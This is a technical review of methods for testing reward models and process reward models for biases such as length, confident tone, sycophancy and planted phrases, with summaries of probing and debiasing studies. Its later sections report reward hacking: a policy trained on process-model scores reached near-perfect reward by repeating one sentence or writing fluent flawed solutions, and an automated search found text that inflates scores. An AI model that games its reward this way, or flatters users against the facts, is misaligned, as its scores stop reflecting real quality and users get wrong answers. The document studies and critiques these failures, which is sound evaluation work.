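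Whether lost content harms the estimate depends on the attribute being measured. In an example from Reber and colleagues, the original answer listed five hit songs from the early 2000s and scored 0.102. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote only "Here are some songs from the 2000s," which scored 0.059. Asked to make that helpful again, it added a friendly opening but no songs, and the score rose to 0.068. The single-rewrite effect is therefore 0.043 (0.102 − 0.059), and the RATE effect is 0.009 (0.068 − 0.059). RATE misses most of the effect of helpfulness here because the songs were what made the original answer helpful. If the tester wanted to measure the effect of length alone, it would be an advantage that both rewrites leave out the songs.

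The two methods can even disagree about the direction of the effect. One ELI5 answer explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good:

| Version | Approximate words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, short | 70 | 0.113 |
| Lengthened | 117 | 0.127 |
| Shortened again | 56 | 0.138 |

The estimated effect of extra length is +0.013 points with a single rewrite and -0.011 with RATE. The original contained the garbled phrase "by opposing muscles to contract", which GPT-4o corrected while lengthening the answer, so the single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of the correction. RATE's comparison is also imperfect, because it covers a bigger difference in length and the final version is more direct as well as shorter. Score differences for one answer are weak evidence about the effect of length in general.

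Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, give another reason to separate wordiness from content. They asked GPT-4 to compare answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Answers written to be more detailed won more often than the ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. When they pasted the same answer three times, which added length but no information, its win rate fell below 50%. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information in the answer. Repetition also makes an answer worse to read, so this test does not perfectly isolate the effect of length.

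The small RATE effects for length most likely mean that the tested reward models' scores depended little on the kind of extra words GPT-4o adds and removes. Natural long answers often contain more information, and a model may reward them for that. This could be correct for a model meant to measure helpfulness. A model meant to measure only factual accuracy should not reward extra information, and a near-zero RATE result wouldn't rule out that it does.

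### Improving the rewrites

Stricter instructions can bring a length test closer to the first assumption. *VoirDire* (2026) tells its rewriting model to keep "every fact, number, name and claim" when shortening and to add nothing new, then checks the length and the overlap in wording. Comparing the claims in the two rewrites, as when building stress pairs, would catch some of what these checks miss. Testers should also report how many words the rewriting added or removed, since "longer" could mean 20 extra words or 300.

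Reading a sample of the rewrites catches stranger failures. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. When Reber and colleagues asked it to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, and then to change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Neutral questions have no clear sentiment to reverse, so it is better to leave them out.

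Another option is to make both versions directly from the original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) does this with research papers, producing versions with more and less of each of six rhetorical features. The rewriting model processes each version once, so it should tidy both in similar ways, and neither version is made from a rewrite that has already lost something. But the same bias remains if one direction adds content and the other removes it.

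It also helps to control for general sensitivity to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing against paraphrases that alter about as many tokens as the edit under test. RATE is less exposed to this problem because it averages gains against losses, so random changes in score tend to cancel. A count of how often the score moved, or a claim about any single answer, would still be exposed.

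All these methods require the tester to name the attribute first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest what a reward model rewards in the higher-scoring of two answers. The first test of a suggestion adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and the second removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, and those of the trained models passed 38% to 48% of the time. Each test relies on a single rewrite, which may also tidy the answer and so raise its score. This could help a wrong suggestion pass the first test and make a right one fail the second. These suggestions would be good candidates for a RATE test.

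Even an accurate estimate of the effect does not show whether the model is wrong to reward the attribute. To check this, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge 100 of the rewritten pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. The models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

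## Confidently wrong answers and fluent but broken reasoning

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a quality model with a human majority for jargon and lists. This comparison works only if the feature being tested doesn't mislead people too, and a confident tone often misleads them.

Tone is also harder to measure than length. "The treaty dates from 1848" is confident without containing any word that marks it as confident, and "may" can express doubt or permission. Rewriting the tone can change the claim. "This drug is safe" and "this drug may be safe" mean different things, so a hedge, unlike bold type, is not purely a surface feature. Penalizing length can also accidentally make a policy more overconfident.

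### How an assertive tone affected human raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had chat models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and unsure, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

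The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. (These results leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.)

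Rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, possibly in part because good answers sound more assertive. The researchers who supplied the expert labels knew the hypothesis, and the models are from 2023, so the exact figures may not carry over to current data.

A separate check suggests that first impressions affected the raters more generally. When an answer had been written for a different prompt, raters marked it as less factual as well as off-topic, even though they were instructed to judge the facts independently of the prompt.

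If raters favor confident-sounding answers, held-out labels from the same raters would share that bias. A test of whether the model rewards a confident tone over correctness therefore needs an answer key, or experts who look up the facts.

### Crossing correctness with confidence

The basic test uses questions with settled answers. For each question, the tester writes a right and a wrong answer, each in a confident and a hedged version. The right and wrong answers should use the same hedge, such as "I'm not certain, but I think". The confident version needs an opening of similar length, or the test will also measure the effect of length. A third version with no opening shows whether the confident opening raises the score or the hedge lowers it.

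The table gives invented average scores for three scorers.

| Scorer | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by tone | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Ignores tone | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rewards well-placed confidence | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Three numbers summarise each row:

correctness effect = average of (right − wrong) over the two tones

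confidence effect = average of (confident − hedged) over right and wrong answers

interaction = (confident − hedged) for right answers − (confident − hedged) for wrong answers

For the first scorer, being right adds 0.6 points to a confident answer and 1.4 to a hedged one, so the average correctness effect is 1.0. Confidence adds 0.8 points to a right answer and 1.6 to a wrong one, so the average confidence effect is 1.2 and the interaction is −0.8.

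| Scorer | Correctness effect | Confidence effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by tone | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Ignores tone | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewards well-placed confidence | 2.0 | 0.0 | +1.2 |

The first scorer ranks the right answer higher whenever the tones match, so a test with matched tones would not expose its preference for confident answers. The scorer fails when it compares a hedged right answer (2.2) with a confident wrong one (2.4). The margin in that stress pair always equals the correctness effect minus the confidence effect, here 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. With Bradley-Terry scores, a margin of −0.2 means a 45% chance of preferring the right answer.

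The other two scorers have the same correctness and confidence effects and differ only in the interaction between them. But the interaction depends on the scoring scale. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 may show a negative interaction simply because it already scores right answers near 10, which leaves little room for confidence to raise those scores.

### When a hedge belongs in the answer

If the quality model is supposed to measure only whether the answer is correct, tone should not affect the score. If it is supposed to measure how far a reader can rely on the answer, the score should also depend on calibration, which is how well the confidence of the tone matches the chance that the answer is right. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated writer makes with 70% confidence are true.

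A standard way to reward calibration is the Brier score, written here so that higher is better:

score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a confident answer implies a probability of 95% and a hedged one 60%. A right answer scores 0.998 if confident and 0.840 if hedged, while a wrong one scores 0.098 if confident and 0.640 if hedged. Confidence raises the score by 0.16 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.54 when the answer is wrong, so the interaction between confidence and correctness is +0.70. Confidence raises the average score only if the writer is right more than 77.5% of the time.

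The tester can use a second set of questions where the evidence is incomplete or the answer-writing model is often wrong. On these questions, the quality model should score the hedged version higher than the confident one, even if the confident one happens to be right.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from pairs of legal advice answers in which the worse answer has one specific flaw. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini added the flaws, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones.

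In one group of about 70 test pairs, the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats. Eight reward models preferred the properly hedged answer between 21% and 77% of the time. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored lowest, and FsfairX, one of the models that Reber and colleagues tested for length, reached 40%. No model did very well, so removing caveats seems to be an effective way to make current reward models misjudge legal answers. The pairs can't show whether the models favour confident answers or fail to recognise which caveats the law requires.

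The benchmark also includes 47 general pairs, taken from an older test set, in which the worse answer is fluent but factually wrong. The eight models chose the better answer 62% to 81% of the time. These pairs have no hedged versions, so they cover only part of the 2×2 design.

### Wrong answers that agree with the user

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is easier to test than tone because the tester can change only the prompt and keep the answers the same. For example, the model can score two answers, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney, under three prompts. The first asks for the capital of Australia, the second adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and the third instead adds "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra".

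Scores from different prompts are not directly comparable, so the tester compares the margins between the right and wrong answers. Suppose the margin is 1.0 with no stated belief, 0.2 when the user believes the wrong answer and 1.7 when the user believes the right one. The stated belief moves the margin towards the user's view by an average of 0.75 points. The tester needs the prompt where the user is right because a model might become less accurate when a user offers any opinion, right or wrong.

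Some tests described as sycophancy tests measure something narrower. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced CausalRM, a reward model designed to keep irrelevant features out of the score, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. For their sycophancy test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both.

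The phrase doesn't agree with anything the user believes, so this tests a planted verbal shortcut. The test is useful because the researchers know exactly what the shortcut is and how well it predicts the training labels. If they placed the phrase independently in each answer, exactly one answer contained it in 68% of the training pairs, and that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time.

| Reward model | Ordinary training | Training with planted phrase | Change |
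|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

These are average accuracies on test pairs from the same source as the training data. If the phrase were placed in each answer independently, exactly one answer would contain it in 42% of the test pairs. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and kept its ordinary accuracy on the rest, would score about 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely. CausalRM mostly ignored the phrase, but this result does not show whether it would resist a wrong answer that flatters the user's beliefs.

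The legal benchmark comes closer to answering that question. In another group of about 70 pairs, the worse answer bends its reasoning towards the outcome the user wants. Six of the eight reward models preferred the better answer at least 80% of the time, and the best did so 99% of the time. InternLM2-reward-1.8B scored only 51%. The benchmark lacks a matching set in which the user has no preferred outcome, so some failures may be ordinary legal mistakes rather than sycophancy.

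### Fluent reasoning with a broken step

Wrong conclusions often come with reasoning that reads well. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of legal answers and found accuracies of 87% to 100% when the flawed answer put the burden of proof on the wrong side, but only 46% to 79% when it left out part of a legal test. An answer with an omission may contain no false sentence, so detecting the flaw requires knowing what the answer should have included.

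Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they might seem better able to catch broken reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., ICML 2026) tested open models from the Skywork and Qwen families on maths. The Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the last step's score is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so the lowest step score is used instead.

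The first stage of the study applied eight kinds of edit to existing solutions. GPT-4o made the edits, an automatic check confirmed that each had the intended effect, and people reviewed the cases with the largest score changes. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
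| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits keep the reasoning intact, and scores barely moved. Many outcome reward models did much worse on paraphrases. The last four edits should lower the score, but their effect was uneven. Qwen lowered the score sharply when numbers were changed, but far less when the whole solution belonged to another question.

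The paper's results for mismatched questions are inconsistent. According to its text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with score changes clustered around −0.8, and Qwen mostly misses them, but the averages in its table indicate the opposite.

Some of the corruptions may also be less serious than intended. In one problem about remainders, GPT-4o added the unjustified assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, but this need not change the answer. A model that estimates the chance of success could reasonably leave its score almost unchanged, while a model that detects invalid steps should lower it.

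Each process reward model appears to miss some kinds of broken reasoning, and the kinds seem to differ between models. This fits the evidence better than Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. Their conclusion goes too far for Qwen, whose average falls of 0.78 and 0.85 would be hard to explain if it judged only fluency.

A 2025 workshop paper, also titled *Reward Under Attack*, introduced the same benchmark and eight kinds of edit as part of a framework called PRMProbe. It is almost certainly an earlier version of this first stage. Its abstract also reports stable scores under rewording and missed logical errors, but doesn't mention the later stages.

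The second stage used an automated search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The search worked very well against the smallest Skywork model, worked only slightly against the larger one, and failed against Qwen. Each search used eight solutions and checked the result on another eight, so this is limited evidence about how the models compare in general.

#### Training a policy on the scores

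The third stage used the scores to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition. When the small Skywork model provided the scores, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. When Qwen provided them, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The paper's summary, which reports near-perfect scores with under 4% of answers correct, combines these two runs.

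The policy trained on Qwen's scores had learned to write the same sentence every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a model that penalizes only mistakes won't lower its score. This is the most extreme form of the omission problem from the legal pairs.

The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain. Accuracy was so low that better reasoning can hardly explain most of the remaining gain, which may come from other features that rewording preserves, such as the number or kind of steps.

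The reward models account for only part of the low accuracy. AIME problems are so hard for a policy of this size that it would have produced few correct solutions to learn from under any reward. Training the same policy on whether its final answers were correct would show how accurate it could realistically have become. But even if that limit is low, the rise in scores without a matching rise in accuracy is still a clear failure.

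### Separating inflated scores from lost accuracy

An edit can raise scores without making them less informative, and it can make them less informative without raising them. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, measured the two effects separately:

inflation rate = share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%

correlation loss = correlation of score with correctness before the edit − the same correlation after it

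An edit that adds 0.2 to every score inflates all the scores without changing the correlation. If an edit instead shuffles the scores among solutions, the correlation disappears even though the average stays the same.

The experiment used 4,687 solutions to maths problems. A language model had inserted a plausible error into the middle of about half of them. Three edits were meant to leave correctness unchanged. The first added steps that only restated or checked earlier work, the second reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and the third added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

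| Process reward model | Correlation before edits | Loss: extra steps | Loss: reordering | Loss: confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

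| Process reward model | Inflated: extra steps | Inflated: reordering | Inflated: confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Confident phrases had little effect. On Math-Shepherd, they reduced the correlation about as much as neutral filler text, which reduced it by 0.012. Human raters' bias towards an assertive tone therefore doesn't seem to carry over strongly to these models, at least for stock phrases in maths. But the edit added the phrases to right and wrong solutions alike, so an equal bonus for both would not show up in the correlation. A 2×2 test would measure that bonus directly.

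Extra steps did more damage. Shihab and colleagues show why for a model whose overall score is the average of its step scores. If a solution has k steps with an average score of a, and the edit inserts m steps with an average score of b, the overall score changes by

m / (k + m) × (b − a)

Suppose six steps have an average score of 0.6. Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average by 0.075, to 0.675, which is enough to count as inflated. Restatements are easy to get right, so a model can give them high scores while giving lower scores to the steps that advance the reasoning. Using the lowest step score as the overall score would remove this arithmetic advantage, although an inserted step might still affect how the model scores later ones. Testers should therefore combine step scores the same way as the system they plan to deploy.

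On Math-Shepherd, the extra steps lowered the average score by 0.027 but still reduced correlation by 0.128. A tester who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

Shihab and colleagues' explanation for reordering is less convincing. They attribute the loss of correlation to noise unrelated to correctness. To cause Math-Shepherd's loss, such noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores. In their plot, however, corrupted solutions gain points while correct ones stay roughly where they were. The change therefore depends on correctness, and it is worse than noise because it specifically helps wrong solutions.

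Some of the reordered solutions may also have become invalid. In a sample of 500 edited solutions, three annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found, but people did not check the full set. Any model that gave the invalid solutions lower scores was correct to do so.

### Why an invariance test needs a sensitivity test

RLHFlow-PRM was the most stable model in the inflation table. Its scores rarely rose by more than 10%, whatever the edit. But they had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with, so they may be stable because they respond to very little in the text, whether surface features or correctness.

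Yang, Yang and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on maths solutions. They changed only the final answer, making a right answer wrong in 700 solutions and a wrong answer right in another 700. The table shows how often the score moved in the correct direction.

| Reward model | Score fell after right became wrong | Score rose after wrong became right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
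| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

InfoRM was the second most robust method against the planted phrase, but its maths version usually failed to respond correctly when the answer changed. These results show that a training method can look robust on an invariance test in one domain and produce a model that barely reacts to correctness in another. They don't prove that one model had both properties, because the two tests used separately trained models.

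Swapping the final answer in both directions can show whether a model is only detecting a contradiction between the answer and the working. Such a model would lower its score even when a right answer replaced a wrong one, because the working would still lead to a different answer. CausalRM usually raised its score in that case, which rules out this explanation. Whether it should raise its score depends on what it is meant to measure. A right answer attached to faulty working is an improvement if the model measures final answers, but not if it measures reasoning.

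## Reading the model's internal representations

When Yang and colleagues swapped the final answer of a maths solution, InfoRM's score usually failed to move in the right direction. Scores alone can't show whether the model failed to detect the change or detected it but did not use it in the score. A tester who has the model's weights can look for evidence of either in its internal representations.

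A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra part on top. As the language model reads the prompt and the answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, known as activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. The extra part, the reward head, turns the last layer's list for the final token into the score. The head is usually linear:

r = w·h + b

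Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

### Training a probe for a surface feature

A probe is a small classifier or regression that reads a feature from the activations. To build one for length, the tester needs a concise and a wordy version of the same right answer to each of several hundred questions. The tester runs every version through the reward model, saves h, and uses half the questions to train a logistic regression that predicts which version is the wordy one. A simpler probe uses the difference between two averages:

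u = (average h of wordy answers − average h of concise answers), rescaled to size 1

The number u·h then measures how far an answer lies in the wordy direction. We can test the probe on the remaining questions, often by computing its AUC, the chance that it gives a random wordy answer a higher value than a random concise one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about length, which is expected even if the reward head doesn't use it. Reward training usually starts from a language model, which has to track features such as how long a text has run and whether it is in the middle of a list in order to predict the next word. A low AUC is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use length, because it may store the feature in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

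### Controls for probes

With 4,096 numbers per answer and 500 training answers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. High accuracy on the training answers is therefore not evidence that the model represents quality. Testing on new answers helps, but a probe can still do well on them by memorising accidental associations.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The tester gives each distinct word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word received which label. For a probe that reads the final token, the tester could toss a coin to label each word that an answer might end with, and make sure that the same words recur in the test answers. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.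 If a probe for lists is 95% accurate and its control is 60% accurate, the selectivity is 35 points. If the control reaches 92%, the 95% mostly reflects the power of the probe.

A second control runs the same probe on the language model as it was before reward training. If the probe predicts length equally well there, reward training did not put length into the activations. A rise in probe accuracy from 70% before reward training to 97% after it would suggest that the training made length more prominent, though the reward head might still not use it.

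The third control is to balance quality between the long and short answers used to build the length probe. Suppose 80% of the long answers are good but only 20% of the short ones are. The difference between the two groups' average representations then contains the whole effect of length plus 60% of the effect of quality (0.8 − 0.2), so the "length" probe partly measures quality. If both groups have the same share of good answers, the quality part cancels. Stress pairs can be used to check the probe. It should separate long from short among right answers alone and among wrong answers alone, and it should not separate right from wrong when the lengths match.

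### From readable to used

With a linear head, it is easy to calculate how much the score depends on a direction. Moving h by a distance d along u changes the score by

change in score = d(w·u)

Suppose wordy answers lie 2 units further along u than concise ones, and w·u is 0.3. Moving that distance along u raises the score by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead gives a 65% chance that a rater would prefer the wordier of two otherwise equal answers. If w·u were zero, the score would not change, even though the probe could be just as accurate. The tester should base d on the distance between real answers, because a much larger shift produces activations that no text would cause.

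For the difference-of-averages probe, a tester could have found the same 0.6 by subtracting the concise answers' average score from the wordy answers' average score. That difference is w times the difference between their average activations, which equals d(w·u). The direction is more useful for examining and correcting answers that were not in the comparison.

There is no such shortcut at earlier layers, so the tester has to change the activations, run the rest of the model and measure how the score changes. Changing the activations by the same distance in random directions shows how much of the effect would come from any change of that size.

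### Removing a feature by projection

The opposite test deletes the feature. The projection

h′ = h − (u·h)u

sets an answer's position along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The score changes by −(u·h)(w·u). If the model's preference for long answers disappears, the preference ran through that direction.

The trouble starts when the surface direction overlaps with the direction for substance. Let v be the unit direction for correctness, and suppose u·v = 0.6, w·u = 0.3 and w·v = 0.5. Before the projection, moving one unit along v raises the score by 0.5. Afterwards it raises the score by only

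w·v − (u·v)(w·u) = 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32

so the projection has removed 36% of the model's response to correctness. The overlap may come from the model, or from a probe trained on data in which long answers were usually better. Balanced data can fix only the second problem.

A removal can also look more effective than it is. For the difference-of-averages probe at the last layer, the projection makes the average scores of the wordy and concise training answers exactly equal in any model, so it is almost guaranteed to work, on average, on very similar test answers. Results on different kinds of text, and on ordinary accuracy, are much more informative.

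### What removal did in five reward models

Fein and colleagues used this method on the five reward models from their length experiment. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the oldest, from 2023, is built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The researchers computed difference-of-averages probes from the last layer and removed them by projection.

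The table combines two of their results for length. The AUC comes from a logistic regression on the last layer. The other columns show how much more often, in percentage points, the model ranked the right answer above a wrong one when the right answer was wordy instead of concise.

| Reward model | Length readable (AUC) | Effect of wordiness | Effect after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
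| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.996 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 1.000 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.000 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.999 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

How accurately length could be read from a model's internal representations was a poor guide to how much the model used it. Length was almost perfectly readable in all four newer models, but the effect of wordiness ranged from 7.5 to 25 points. Length was least readable in DeBERTa, which had the largest wordiness effect of all.

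Removal shrank the effect a lot in four models but only slightly in Skywork's Llama model, a change that was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the concise answers barely changed in the newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy on those answers was already at chance (49.5%) before removal. Its accuracy on the wordy answers fell from 83.7% to chance, so the earlier score had come almost entirely from length.

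#### Hedges and stated confidence

The uncertainty probe compared "The answer is X" with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 9 points in DeBERTa and by 23 to 31 points in the newer models. After removal, the penalty was between −4 and +2 points. On maths questions, the models scored a hedged wrong answer higher than a direct wrong one 1% to 27% of the time before removal and 46% to 66% of the time after.

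The remaining preference depended on whether the model could rank the unhedged answers correctly. When it could, it chose the direct version of the right answer over the hedged one 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with usually less than 50% when it could not. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's own uncertainty now shapes its preference. A more mundane explanation is that any extra phrase may pull both high and low scores towards the middle. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

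A related experiment shows the danger of overlap. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and noted which version a model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between that level and whether the model had ranked the right answer first. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI's model. Those last two had been the best at matching confidence to correctness, so the removal apparently took out useful information. Removing only half of the projection onto those directions left Skywork's Llama model at 0.35 and raised AllenAI's to 0.33.

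#### Position, sycophancy and style

All five models also favoured certain positions in a list of options. On multiple-choice maths, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions of the right answer, and removal cut this to 4.3. Skywork's Llama model had a smaller spread, which removal did not reduce (7.6 before, 7.7 after).

Removing a direction from the models' representations did not fix sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each model got right without a hint and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then preferred the user's answer between 24% (Skywork's Qwen 8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. On BigBench, a mixed set of tasks, removing the agreement direction from the Qwen 8B model lowered this figure from 36.5% to 16.0%. But right suggestions had corrected the model on 57.0% of the questions it would otherwise have missed, and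 that fell to 16.8%. AllenAI's model got worse in both respects on maths. This is what one would expect if the model has a single direction for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right. Logistic regressions could only weakly separate agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.77.

The last bias was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pair of models. The researchers class this bias as resistant to removal but report no attempt to remove it.

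Their supporting evidence is also weak. They trained a classifier on each feature, removed the feature's direction, and trained another classifier on what was left. For style, the AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. For position in Skywork's Llama model, which they count as a simple bias, it fell from 0.64 to 0.52. By this measure, style looks about as removable as position. In the smallest Skywork model, by contrast, a classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.77 after one removal, so a single direction did not hold all of the length information.

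#### The cost, and other kinds of text

No removal lowered any model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 2.3 points. Removing the length, position, uncertainty and confidence directions together lowered the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model from 89.4% to 88.9%. The measured losses were therefore small, although the paper's formal test rules out only losses of 5 points or more.

It is less clear how far the corrections carried over to other text. On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction derived from school maths cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but in AllenAI's model it raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as undoing an unfair penalty on long answers, which is reasonable only if the longer answers in that benchmark deserved higher scores. For the uncertainty probe, GPT-5.1 rated expressed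 uncertainty in 257 pairs of answers whose order had changed. The newly preferred answers scored 3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for the previous favourites. The probe had picked up something more general than one stock phrase, but the shift was small.

The researchers also used each model to pick the best of 64 maths solutions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. For open-ended prompts, they built new length probes instead of reusing the ones from maths, and a tester should probably do the same.

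### Changing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up the activations, whereas projection changes one direction that runs through all the activations. CIRM covers five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with that feature across 500 examples. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces each of those neurons' activity with its median value, so the neurons no longer differ between answers, whatever their length or layout.

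CIRM edited about 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and under 0.1% of those in FsfairX, another reward model. The table compares CIRM with a crude alternative that subtracts 0.001 points per character.

| Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | RewardBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| GRM with length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
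| GRM with CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off between the two columns. The table suggests that this is simply because CIRM hardly changed anything. FsfairX still had a 17-point gap between the columns, and it did slightly worse than before on the hard part of RM-Bench. The 500 examples used to choose the number of neurons also came from RewardBench, so even the small gains there may be slightly overstated.

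The results from training policies look better. When GRM labelled the training pairs for a Llama model, CIRM raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. But after a statistical correction for length, the penalty scored higher, at 44.5% against CIRM's 41.9%. With a Gemma policy and GRM's labels, CIRM slightly lowered both the raw win rate and the score on a second benchmark. It isn't clear why such a small change in the reward model's accuracy helped the Llama policy as much as it did.

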